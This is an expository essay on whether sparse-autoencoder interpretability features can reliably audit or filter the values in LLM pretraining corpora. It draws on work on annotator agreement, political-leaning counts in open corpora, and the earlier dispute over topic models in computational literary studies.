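# Can interpretability features reliably audit the values in pretraining data?

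## Background: training text, model features and the proposal to audit values with them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. These documents contain praise, condemnation and unstated assumptions, and a model that learns to predict the text may reproduce some of those attitudes.

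Interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, offers a possible way to check. Researchers can split a model's internal state into thousands or millions of separate patterns, called features, and attach a short description to each. Some now use features to describe text collections, and a few have used them to decide what text to leave out of training. The further proposal is to audit values by using features to learn what is endorsed or condemned in a corpus, and perhaps to filter the corpus accordingly.

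### The corpus and why developers filter it

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists C4, The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb and half a dozen others that draw on it and compete mainly on how they filter it. The paper notes that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched, so crawling and filtering both select the text before training starts. Developers then add other material. For example, the 20.7 trillion tokens used to train the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also include code, PDF documents and a large amount of synthetic text.

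Nobody can read a collection of this size. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to an average of 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024). At that speed, one person reading without a break would need close to 200,000 years, though this figure is rough because much of the corpus is code or in other languages. Even the small and unusually well documented corpus in *OPEN-1B* (2026), about 450 billion tokens, would take some 2,700 years.

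Reading a random sample works well for finding common properties but fails for rare ones. If one document in a million has some property, a sample of a thousand documents will miss it 999 times in 1,000. Keyword search covers the whole corpus, but it finds only the words that somebody thought to look up.

Developers still filter training text, mostly for mundane reasons. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the usual list: to keep the right languages, raise quality, drop near-duplicates, strip personal information, keep test questions out of the training text, and respect licences and copyright. For one of its sources, *OPEN-1B* keeps only the documents that a classifier scores at 3 or more for educational quality, which is about a quarter of them. It is now less clear that quality filters are worthwhile at every scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million parameters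 predicted held-out text better when they trained long enough on the unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions, though the pools held at most 10 billion tokens.

Developers also filter training data for safety. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* pipeline includes a classifier for content that the developer's policies prohibit, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that most frontier laboratories do some filtering of this kind. They focus on dangerous capabilities, which are hard to remove from a model once it has them, but they also sketch how filtering could be used for alignment. A developer might try to shift a model's character by filtering for "fuzzy" traits, or reduce the number of stories about misbehaving AI in case models learn to imitate them. Rathi and Radford did not test this, but they expect their results to carry over to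 it. That expectation is about as close as the filtering literature comes to the proposal to audit and filter for values.

### From activations to features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. This vector is called an activation, and it depends on context. The activation at "virus" is different in a passage about influenza than in one about a hacked laptop. Word embeddings, an older method, assign each word a single vector, learned from the words that appear near it, and use that vector in every passage.

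An activation may contain thousands of numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs for discovery, gives the intuition that any one sentence involves only a few of the very many concepts in a whole dataset.

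Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard version, which they applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns the activation **x** into a strength for every feature *i*:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights, eᵢ · **x** multiplies each number in **x** by its weight and adds up the results, and cᵢ is a learned offset. If the total is negative, the feature is off. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from one learned direction dᵢ per feature, scaled by that feature's strength, plus a constant vector b:

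**x̂** = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight. The formula includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because without them the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

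A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, "food", "law" and "food safety rules", with b equal to zero. Their directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. If the activation at some token is (3, 4), the SAE can rebuild it exactly with 3 units of "food" plus 4 of "law", or with 5 units of "food safety rules" alone. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second. Setting every strength to zero would remove the penalty but leave an error of 3² + 4² = 25. An encoder that suits this case has weights (1, −1) for the first feature, (−2, 1) for the second, and (0.9, 1.2) with an offset of −2.5 for the third. The totals are −1, −2 and 5, so the strengths are 0, 0 and 5.

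The activation was described as "food safety rules" because that was the most compact description the available directions allowed. If training had produced a different third direction, the same activation might have been described as food plus law.

Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest SAE, about two thirds of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Some of the features that were active were specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for transit infrastructure. Other designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active features. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs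 for seven of its own models that keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token.

### How features get their labels

Training produces features as numbered directions, without labels such as "food" or "law", so the labels have to be added afterwards by working out what each feature responds to. Because there are tens of thousands of features, this is usually done with another language model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common method in which they give a language model ten phrases on which a feature is active and ten on which it is not, and ask for a short label that captures what the active ones share.

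Researchers can also start from a concept and look for features that track it. The Qwen Team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages, counted how often each feature was active in the two groups, and kept the few features with the largest difference. Their classifier labels a text toxic if any of these features is active anywhere in it. In English, this crude rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on held-out texts. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags; 1 is perfect.) The method requires labeled texts but not labeled features. Toxicity is probably the closest thing to a value that developers now detect with SAE features, but it is as much a property of language as of opinion, and an essay can endorse cruelty in polite language.

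In measurement theory, a measurement has *reliability* if repeating it gives the same answer, and *validity* if it measures what its user claims it measures. If a feature labelled "moral condemnation" is in fact active on courtroom vocabulary, running the same SAE twice over the same text will return identical counts. The measurement is perfectly reliable in that narrow sense, but it is not a valid measure of condemnation. An auditor would also want more demanding forms of reliability, with similar answers after retraining the SAE from scratch or switching to another language model, and identical counts from one SAE don't guarantee that.

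### Three ways to use features on training data

In the *reading use*, an analyst describes a corpus by running it through a reader model and counting which features are active. The reader model need not have trained on that text. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of 65,536 features. For each document, they took the highest strength each feature reached at any token and converted it to present or absent. They then compared feature frequencies between datasets or looked for pairs of features that occurred together. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. This method costs less than asking a language model about each document, and one pass covers thousands of concepts, including ones nobody thought to ask about. Topic models are an older method for this kind of unsupervised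 inventory, and they describe each document as a mixture of recurring word patterns.

The *tracing use* involves inferring from a trained model back to the text it was trained on. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels, mostly from the nineteenth century, and took its features as evidence about the novels' themes. They present the method as a way to audit datasets too large to examine by hand. Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, so if the method works, outsiders with access to a model's activations could use it to learn something about the unpublished text.

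In the *filtering use*, a developer removes text because of its features and expects the trained model to differ as a result. Rathi and Radford give the fullest example, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used one language model to label the features of an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B and another to sort the labels into medical and non-medical. After discarding labels that scored poorly on an automatic check, they had about 600 medical features. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong there (four standard deviations above their mean), then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active. Running the SAE over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they marked a sample, trained a small classifier on it, and used the classifier to filter the corpus. Their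 largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

Researchers can also use SAE features to choose which text to keep. *Follow the Features* (2026) breaks fine-tuning examples (data from a smaller, later round of training) into SAE features, then builds a reduced dataset around the features it ranks as most important.

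### Six premises

None of these papers states the whole argument for auditing values with features. Pieced together from what they do and what they recommend, it needs six premises:

1. Value content can be defined. There is a workable account of what a text endorses or condemns, as distinct from what it mentions or describes.
2. Features are reproducible and better than chance. A repeat of the training brings back much the same ones, and they outperform what the same procedure would find where there was nothing to find.
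3. Labels are accurate. A feature labelled "praise of obedience" is active on praise of obedience, and on little else.
4. Feature counts measure what the text says. If a feature is active in 2% of documents, that figure tells an auditor something dependable about how many documents have the property.
5. A model's features reveal its training data.
6. Removing flagged text changes the trained model in the way the developer predicted.

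The three uses do not need the same ones.

| Premise | Reading | Tracing | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Value content can be defined | needed | needed | needed |
| 2. Features reproducible and better than chance | needed | needed | needed |
| 3. Labels accurate | needed | needed | usually needed |
| 4. Feature counts measure what text says | needed | not needed | needed |
| 5. Features reveal training data | not needed | needed | not needed |
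| 6. Removal changes the model as predicted | not needed | not needed | needed |

Reading does not need premise 5 because the analyst has the text and uses the model only as an instrument. Tracing does not need premise 4 because there is no text to count over, and for the same reason it depends heavily on premise 5. Filtering can sometimes do without premise 3, since a developer can pick features by comparing two sets of example texts, as the Qwen Team did for toxicity, without consulting a label. The result then depends on the examples, and whoever sorted them needed premise 1. Filtering also needs a stricter form of premise 4 than reading does, because errors that cancel out in a corpus-wide percentage do not cancel when each one deletes a passage or lets it through.

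## What it means for a corpus to contain values

An audit of values needs a rule for deciding which documents count. Suppose somebody posts online that feminism divides society, and somebody else replies that only people who have read nothing but feminism's critics believe this. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues collected many such pairs in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). The posts in each pair share a topic and often a phrase, but take opposite sides.

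A document has value content if a competent reader of the whole document would take it to present something, in its own voice, as good, bad, required or forbidden. This excludes much text that is only about values. A newspaper report can mention torture, describe a government that practises it and quote an official who defends it, all without endorsing or condemning it. A document can also presuppose something, taking it for granted without arguing for it or stating it.

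Gligorić and colleagues asked language models whether each post used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, which had the lowest overall error rate of the three models they tried, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to moderate the replies by judging whether each was itself hateful or false, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the mentions it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised. Models have improved much since 2024, but auditing trillions of tokens requires methods that use little compute per token, and these tend to rely on words and topics.

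### Hard cases

An article against racism that quotes a slur is easy to classify on this definition, because it mentions the slur and condemns its use. Filters built on word lists still get it wrong, and they also remove text unevenly. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl. One was the word list used to filter the C4 corpus, which flags any sentence containing a listed word. It removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men.

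Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed are harder to classify, because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. LlamaGuard 3, a moderation model from Meta, assigned largely the same hazard categories to reclaimed and derogatory uses. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Web corpora rarely record who wrote a text, so an auditor needs a "cannot tell" label.

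The narrator of a humane novel may recommend cruelty for 300 pages, and a reader who finishes the book will still understand it as an attack on people like the narrator. The definition applies to the whole book, but an SAE gives its feature strengths token by token, and a developer who filters passages judges each one without the ending that changes its meaning. It is also unclear whether a model learns from the individual sentences or from the book as a whole, since developers often cut long books into pieces for training.

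A legal code seldom calls anything wicked, but it forbids and requires actions, which the definition counts as value content. A criminal code therefore condemns theft. If a historian puts a repealed slave code online with an introduction deploring it, the page as a whole condemns slavery. If a scraper keeps the code but drops the introduction, the document in the corpus instead endorses slavery.

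A recipe for a dinner "your husband will love" presupposes that a wife does the cooking. It doesn't praise the arrangement, so on this point it has no value content. One such recipe has little effect, but a million of them could do more than any essay on the subject to teach a model that wives do the cooking, because the model learns to predict what usually comes next. An auditor who wants to catch this has to count presuppositions separately, using a method that looks for regularities across many documents, because judging documents one at a time will miss them.

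### From one document to a corpus

To say that a corpus contains a value is to describe what share of its documents endorse the value, what share condemn it and what share do neither. Shares are needed because documents in the same corpus can disagree: a million may praise obedience while another million mock it. All three shares matter, because two corpora can have the same balance of endorsement and condemnation and still differ in how much they discuss a value. Endorsement and condemnation are balanced in a corpus where 10% of documents endorse obedience and 10% condemn it, and also in a corpus that never mentions obedience, but a model can learn far more about obedience from the first corpus.

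Even an exact share does not measure how much those documents influence a model. OLMo 3, an open model, was pretrained in two stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage used 4.05 terabytes of text and 90% of the computation, while the second used 180 gigabytes of more heavily filtered text and the other 10%. Each gigabyte in the second stage therefore received about two and a half times as much training. A value common only in the second collection would get more weight than its share of the combined text suggests.

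### Two coding schemes

Researchers who measure values in text mostly borrow a list of values from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory lists five, each pairing a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) give a demand for equal access to healthcare regardless of income as an example of fairness, and a call to respect one's elders as an example of authority.

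The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that guide people across situations. His refined theory has 19 values, such as humility, tradition and concern for nature, arranged in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos that human coders labelled for these values. For example, the coders labelled a sentence calling for more environmental protection "Universalism: nature".

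Many studies that use these schemes record which value a text is about but not which side it takes. The coders of the Schwartz sentences noted whether each value was "attained" or "constrained", but Yeste and Rosso merge the two into a single label. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), which uses the same data, also merges them because it examines only whether a value is present. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a language model scores each value from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text contradicts the value, 2 means the value is absent, and 3 means it is mentioned but unimportant. The study keeps only scores of 4 and above, so it groups texts that attack tradition with texts that have nothing to do with it.

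Either choice can be reasonable for a given study, but an auditor can't use the result to learn what a corpus endorses. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) is closer to what an auditor needs. Under its guidelines, annotators count a sentence that violates a value as expressing that value, and a separate model then classifies the sentence as for or against it.

### How far people agree

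Developers can check a classifier or a feature only against human judgement, so it matters how well people agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, or a relative of it for more than two people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Raw percentages can be misleading. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time on whether a value was relevant to a situation, yet kappa was only 0.07. Nearly all the answers were the same, so people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed about 89.5% of the time.

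Skorski and Landowska report a variant of the agreement score that always sets chance agreement at one half. The judgements in *Value Kaleidoscope* would score 0.81 on this variant, which gives higher scores to rare categories. Even so, crowd workers who marked moral foundations in news text scored only 0.33 to 0.44. Trained coders scored 0.52 to 0.71 on tweets and 0.64 to 0.83 on Reddit comments.

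Results for Schwartz's values are also mixed. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two people each picked the most prominent of ten values in short Russian texts and agreed 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.58). In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), annotators agreed well about a text's topic but much less about its values, so a method validated on topics may do worse on values.

The largest of these studies found the least agreement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for all 19 values, after a short training and a test. The rank correlation between two people's orderings of the values for the same post averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. For example, everybody agreed that the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether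 it expressed humility.

Epstein and colleagues point out that this figure overstates the disagreement. If two people each see one value in a post but not the same one, the correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. The calculation also drops any post in which neither person sees a value. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post, so auditors who hire different coders may get different results.

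Agreement can be high when the question is narrow. In *MAVEN* (2026), eight people scored 600 items, each an image with text, on dimensions such as peace, equity and democracy. Their rubric had 12 indicators per dimension, and they marked each indicator as supported, opposed or irrelevant, so it recorded direction as well. Kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, which is the best evidence that premise 1 can be met. But such a narrow rubric defines "justice" only by its 12 indicators, so somebody who understands justice differently will find the scores reliable but not valid.

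Agreement was at the other extreme for the posts that Chance and Chang used. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had asked members of the targeted communities to annotate these posts without giving them any training. The annotators' agreement, on a similar scale, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. When Chance and Chang later compared models with the majority vote of these annotators, kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30. These low values must partly result from using the majority vote as the standard, since the annotators often had no consensus.

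Yeste and Rosso trained a classifier to decide whether a single sentence expresses any of the 19 values. It reached an F1 of about 0.73, which is not far above the 0.67 or so that a program would score by always answering "yes", since about 51% of the sentences in the test set express some value. For the 19 values taken separately, their best system averaged 0.33. The two values it detected best, nature and tradition, have distinctive vocabularies, so much of its success on them may come from recognizing topics.

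Larger models do better at detecting moral foundations in text. Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels from the pattern of disagreement among annotators. Measured against those labels, the average person missed 52.7% of the texts that expressed a given foundation, while three large models from 2024 and 2025 missed 19.4%. The models had a higher false alarm rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for the average person.

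A machine can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, because it can learn to predict the average judgement of many people. When Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the posts with the most agreement, its ratings matched a given person's about as well as the average rating of eight or more other people did. But an audit can still report only how a particular group of coders would on average have read the corpus, and it cannot show that a feature labelled "moral condemnation" is more accurate than the judgements used to check it.

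### Measuring political leaning directly

Ceron and colleagues measured something close to value content in real training data without using features. They drew random samples from the non-overlapping pretraining corpora of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, leaving out code, mathematics and text in other languages. They then had two mid-sized language models sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. They told the models to consider partisan wording ("estate tax" or "death tax"), the positions a document supports and what it leaves out. The researchers also sorted two smaller datasets used to fine-tune OLMo 3.

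| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, first stage | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, second stage | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3 fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
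| Preference examples | OLMo 3 fine-tuning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, although both are rare. The confidence intervals for the left-to-right ratios are narrow (1.73 to 1.82 for Dolma 3), but they account only for sampling error, not classification errors.

The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. On a test set of news articles that people had rated for slant, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones (its recall). At those rates, a corpus with 1,000 documents of each kind would yield 590 left flags and 750 right flags, a left-to-right ratio of 0.79, and would wrongly appear to lean right. To correct the Dolma 3 ratio for unequal recall, we multiply 1.77 by 0.75/0.59, which gives 2.25. On a second test set, drawn from Dolma itself, recall was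 81% and 89%, and the same correction gives 1.94. Both corrections increase the leftward skew, so unequal recall does not cast doubt on its direction. However, comparing one corpus with another is risky, because recall may differ between news, web pages and chat transcripts.

False alarms are a bigger worry. Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserve the flag, and on the news articles it was 0.83 for left and 0.80 for right. But precision depends on how common the target is, and about 39% of the news test set leaned left, against perhaps 4% of a web corpus. The news results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 8% of the articles that didn't lean left as left-leaning. This false-alarm rate must be lower on Dolma 3, where the classifier flagged less than 4% of all documents as left, but nobody knows how much lower. If it were 1% for each side, about a quarter of the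 left flags and nearly half of the right flags in Dolma 3 would be wrong.

The second test set can't be used to measure how often the classifier labels neutral text as left- or right-leaning, because the part used to test left and right contained 81 left-leaning documents, 64 right-leaning ones and no neutral ones. Ceron and colleagues also picked the set's 200 documents for their closeness to policy topics. Hand-coding a random sample from each corpus would allow a correction for these false alarms.

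In a separate count of documents from news outlets with a known slant, left-leaning outlets again came out well ahead. This supports the direction of the skew, but the count isn't fully independent because it covers only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. The list of outlets is also uneven, with 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning.

### Comparing the data with the models

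Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models take the same positions as their training data. They used eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration and law and order. For each issue, another language model marked documents as supporting it, opposing it or neither, and the stance of a corpus was

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the sample from the Pile, 2,697 documents supported a "liberal society" (such as civil rights and gender equality) and 887 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.51. The score doesn't depend on the total number of documents, so three supporting documents and one opposing document would give almost the same result.

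Two people had first labeled the 200 test documents by hand. Their agreement varied widely by issue, with a kappa of 0.89 for environmental protection, 0.66 for law and order and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Issues with a familiar vocabulary and two well-known sides seem easier to label than budget restraint.

To find the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as the statement that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They gave each model every statement in six wordings with 12 different instructions, and repeated each combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight issues, the stances of models and datasets correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.92 for the base versions of OLMo 3 and Falcon2. For Pythia it was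 0.66 and not statistically significant, which they attribute to the number of invalid answers it gave.

A correlation over eight issues has only eight data points, and the 95% interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues are not independent, since people who favour more welfare spending tend to favour more environmental protection too. Correlation also ignores overall level, so it would not change if a model stood further left than its corpus by the same amount on every issue.

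The corpora's stances are also very similar on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.96 between corpora and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and the Pile. Falcon2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's. Because RefinedWeb and the Pile are so closely correlated, Falcon2's stances must also correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile's, even though Falcon2 was not trained on the Pile. So the result cannot show that a model's stances came from its own corpus rather than from habits common to English text on the web.

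On the issues where English web text leans most strongly one way, models trained on such text tend to lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues call this relationship associative and say that it does not establish whether altering the data would change a model's behaviour. Testing that would require training a second model on an altered corpus.

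## Topic models, distant reading and why that dispute applies to SAE features

Scholars of literature and history were drawing conclusions about culture from patterns in large text collections well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Many used topic models, and in 2019 a public dispute broke out over whether the results meant anything. The dispute also applies to SAE features because the procedure is similar. In both cases, a program finds patterns without being told what to look for, a person or another program names them, and an analyst counts them. Under certain assumptions, training an SAE also mathematically amounts to fitting a topic model.

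### How a topic model works

The standard topic model is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. It starts from a simplified story about how documents come to exist. In this story, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Here are two topics over a vocabulary of five words:

| Word | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
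| patient | 0.5 | 0 |
| dose | 0.3 | 0 |
| trial | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| judge | 0 | 0.4 |
| appeal | 0 | 0.3 |

An imaginary author writes each document in three steps:

1. Draw a mix of topics, such as 75% A and 25% B, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over ways to divide a whole into shares.
2. Draw a length.
3. For each word, draw a topic from the mix, then draw a word from that topic.

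With this mix, the chance that a given word is "trial" is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225. Topic A contributes 0.15 of that, so a "trial" in this document has a 67% chance of coming from topic A. In a document with the opposite mix, it has an 18% chance of coming from topic A. LDA can therefore separate clinical trials from criminal ones to some extent, but only from the other words in the document. The order of the words makes no difference, which is why people call LDA a bag-of-words method.

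In practice the analyst has only the documents, so the program must infer topics and mixes that would make those documents probable. One common method begins by giving every word in every document a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and redraws each word's topic, favouring topics that are already common in that document and in which that word is already common. After many passes, words that tend to appear in the same documents end up in the same topics. The analyst chooses the number of topics in advance and usually deletes very common words such as "the". The resulting topics are numbered, like SAE features, and the analyst looks at each topic's most probable words to name it.

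### What scholars hoped to learn

The historian Ben Schmidt points out in *Words Alone* that Blei's group mostly presented LDA as an aid to search. Readers of a large archive could browse the topics first and then open only the articles that interested them. A bad topic would do little more than lead them to a few irrelevant articles.

Literary scholars wanted to use topics as evidence. The literary historian Franco Moretti had coined the phrase "distant reading" around 2000. He argued that critics knew only a tiny part of published literature and could not learn about the rest by reading more closely. Early distant reading made little use of computers, but topic models suited it well.

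In an early study of literary scholarship, *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History of Literary Scholarship?*, Andrew Goldstone and Ted Underwood each fitted a topic model to a leading journal of the field. The models overlapped in some places and diverged in others. Goldstone and Underwood compared them to the same jigsaw puzzle cut into 100 pieces and into 150, where no two pieces match but the picture is the same. That is a fair defence of describing the whole picture, but not of reporting the size of a single piece, because that depends on where the cuts fall.

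Their later study, *The Quiet Transformations of Literary Studies* (2014), shows why the method was attractive. Scholars remember the history of their field as a series of arguments between schools, which leaves out changes too gradual for anybody to argue about. Goldstone and Underwood concluded that some concepts critics treat as fundamental to the discipline are more recent, and have varied more, than critics commonly assume. An auditor of training data is also looking for patterns that nobody stated as a thesis.

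### Da's argument

Earlier critics of quantitative literary research had mostly argued that numbers cannot produce humanistic meaning, as Underwood (2020) notes in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*. Nan Z. Da (2019), in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, took a different approach and re-ran parts of published studies. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

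1. Computational literary studies work mostly from word counts, which leave out position, syntax and context.
2. The purpose of statistical tools is to reduce information so that people can make quick decisions, while literary criticism depends on what the reduction discards.
3. The results that survive checking are therefore obvious, and the results that are not obvious do not survive it.
4. Agreement with what critics already believe does not rescue a result, because word counts can match a claim about literary history for reasons that have nothing to do with it.
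5. Scholars should not use these methods where somebody could get a faster and more accurate answer by reading the texts, and reading literature well may always be such a case.

*Unjust Readings* (Barrett, 2025) objects to the last step, arguing that nobody "just reads" because every reader brings a theory of what to look for.

Da's re-analysis included Goldstone and Underwood's topic model. When she refitted the topics, they changed from one run to the next, and also when she removed 1% of the documents. In her view, a description of a century of scholarship should not depend on so few articles.

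Another was a classifier by Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So that separates English-language haiku from other poems. Da gave it English translations of Chinese couplets, and Japanese poems from long before the haiku existed, and it labelled them haiku. She concluded that it had learned a few keywords that short poems of this kind share, and that it looked accurate only because Long and So had compared haiku with very different poems.

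### The replies

Critical Inquiry, which published the essay, held an online forum about it in April 2019, *Computational Literary Studies* (2019). Long and So replied there that the haiku has a particular history in English, which they had described over more than twelve pages, and that Da had ignored it by treating Chinese couplets as a fair test. This history explains what they meant by a haiku but doesn't show that the classifier detects one. Their accuracy figure holds for the comparison they made and is little evidence of how the classifier would do on harder ones.

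Other replies did more damage. Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, went through several of Da's re-analyses and found mistakes in them. One concerned a study by Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff of the verbs that novels use with "he" and "she". Da called their finding a null result and said that anybody who tests many words at once must apply a stricter threshold for significance. Schmidt applied one, and 81% of the words still passed. (This doesn't show that the differences are large, since small differences are easily significant in a big corpus.)

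Schmidt also looked at Da's treatment of Andrew Piper's work on Augustine's *Confessions*, which plotted sections of the book by their word frequencies. Da said Piper should have rescaled the frequencies to give rare and common words equal influence, and her plots looked very different from his. But the textbook she relied on leaves this choice to the researcher when all the variables have the same unit, and her code deleted common Latin words such as "cum" and "te". When Schmidt re-ran the analysis, the result looked more or less like Piper's original, though Schmidt added that someone else might find it completely different, since nobody had said beforehand what would count as a match.

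Schmidt at first wrote that Da had given LDA the wrong kind of word weights, but withdrew this when Goldstone pointed out a setting in Da's code. Schmidt still objected that Da had used different software with a different fitting method, and apparently without the tuning that Goldstone had done. Da's topics may therefore have been unstable partly because her model was worse.

Piper replied that Da's sample could not support a conclusion about the whole field, even if every one of Da's verdicts were right. Da picked fourteen publications without explaining the choice, applied a different test to each and found that all of them failed. By contrast, when psychologists set out to measure how many findings in their field replicate, they took 100 studies from three journals in one year and defined in advance what would count as a failure. Schmidt made the related point that if the existing studies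 are as badly done as Da says, they cannot show what well-done ones would find.

Critics also disputed the first step of Da's argument. Herrmann, Bories and colleagues (2019), in *Response by the Special Interest Group on Digital Literary Stylistics*, pointed out that scholars in the field also search for words in their context and annotate texts, so they do not all discard syntax and meaning. Katherine Bode, who shares some of Da's doubts about word counts, noted in the Critical Inquiry forum that Da had defined the field as research on word counts and then criticised it for being limited to them.

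Underwood answered the charge about topic models by saying that everybody who uses the method knows different runs give different topics. Scholars use a topic model to explore a corpus and then interpret what they find, rather than treating the model as the one correct description. Mark Algee-Hewitt gave the example of his work on James Thomson's poem *The Seasons*. He noticed a pattern of repeated language with the help of a computer, then built a close reading on it that other critics could judge for themselves.

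Da conceded several errors, including a wrong explanation of the 5% significance threshold. She had also told Underwood to compare detective novels with other fiction of the same period, which he had already done. But she rejected the defence about exploration. She replied that any work involving numbers and their interpretation involves statistics, and that a tool that cannot detect something is no better for exploring it than for proving it. She also said her complaint about topic models had always been that removing one document in a hundred changes the topics, not that nobody could replicate them.

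### What the replies left unanswered

Da did not show that computational methods must fail on literature, and several of her re-analyses were wrong. Still, the reply about exploration doesn't answer her point about robustness when people use topics to measure something. If a scholar uses a topic to find articles and then reads them, it doesn't matter much that another run would have found others. But an auditor's report that 4% of a corpus praises obedience is misleading if slightly different documents would have given 7%, even if everybody understands the method.

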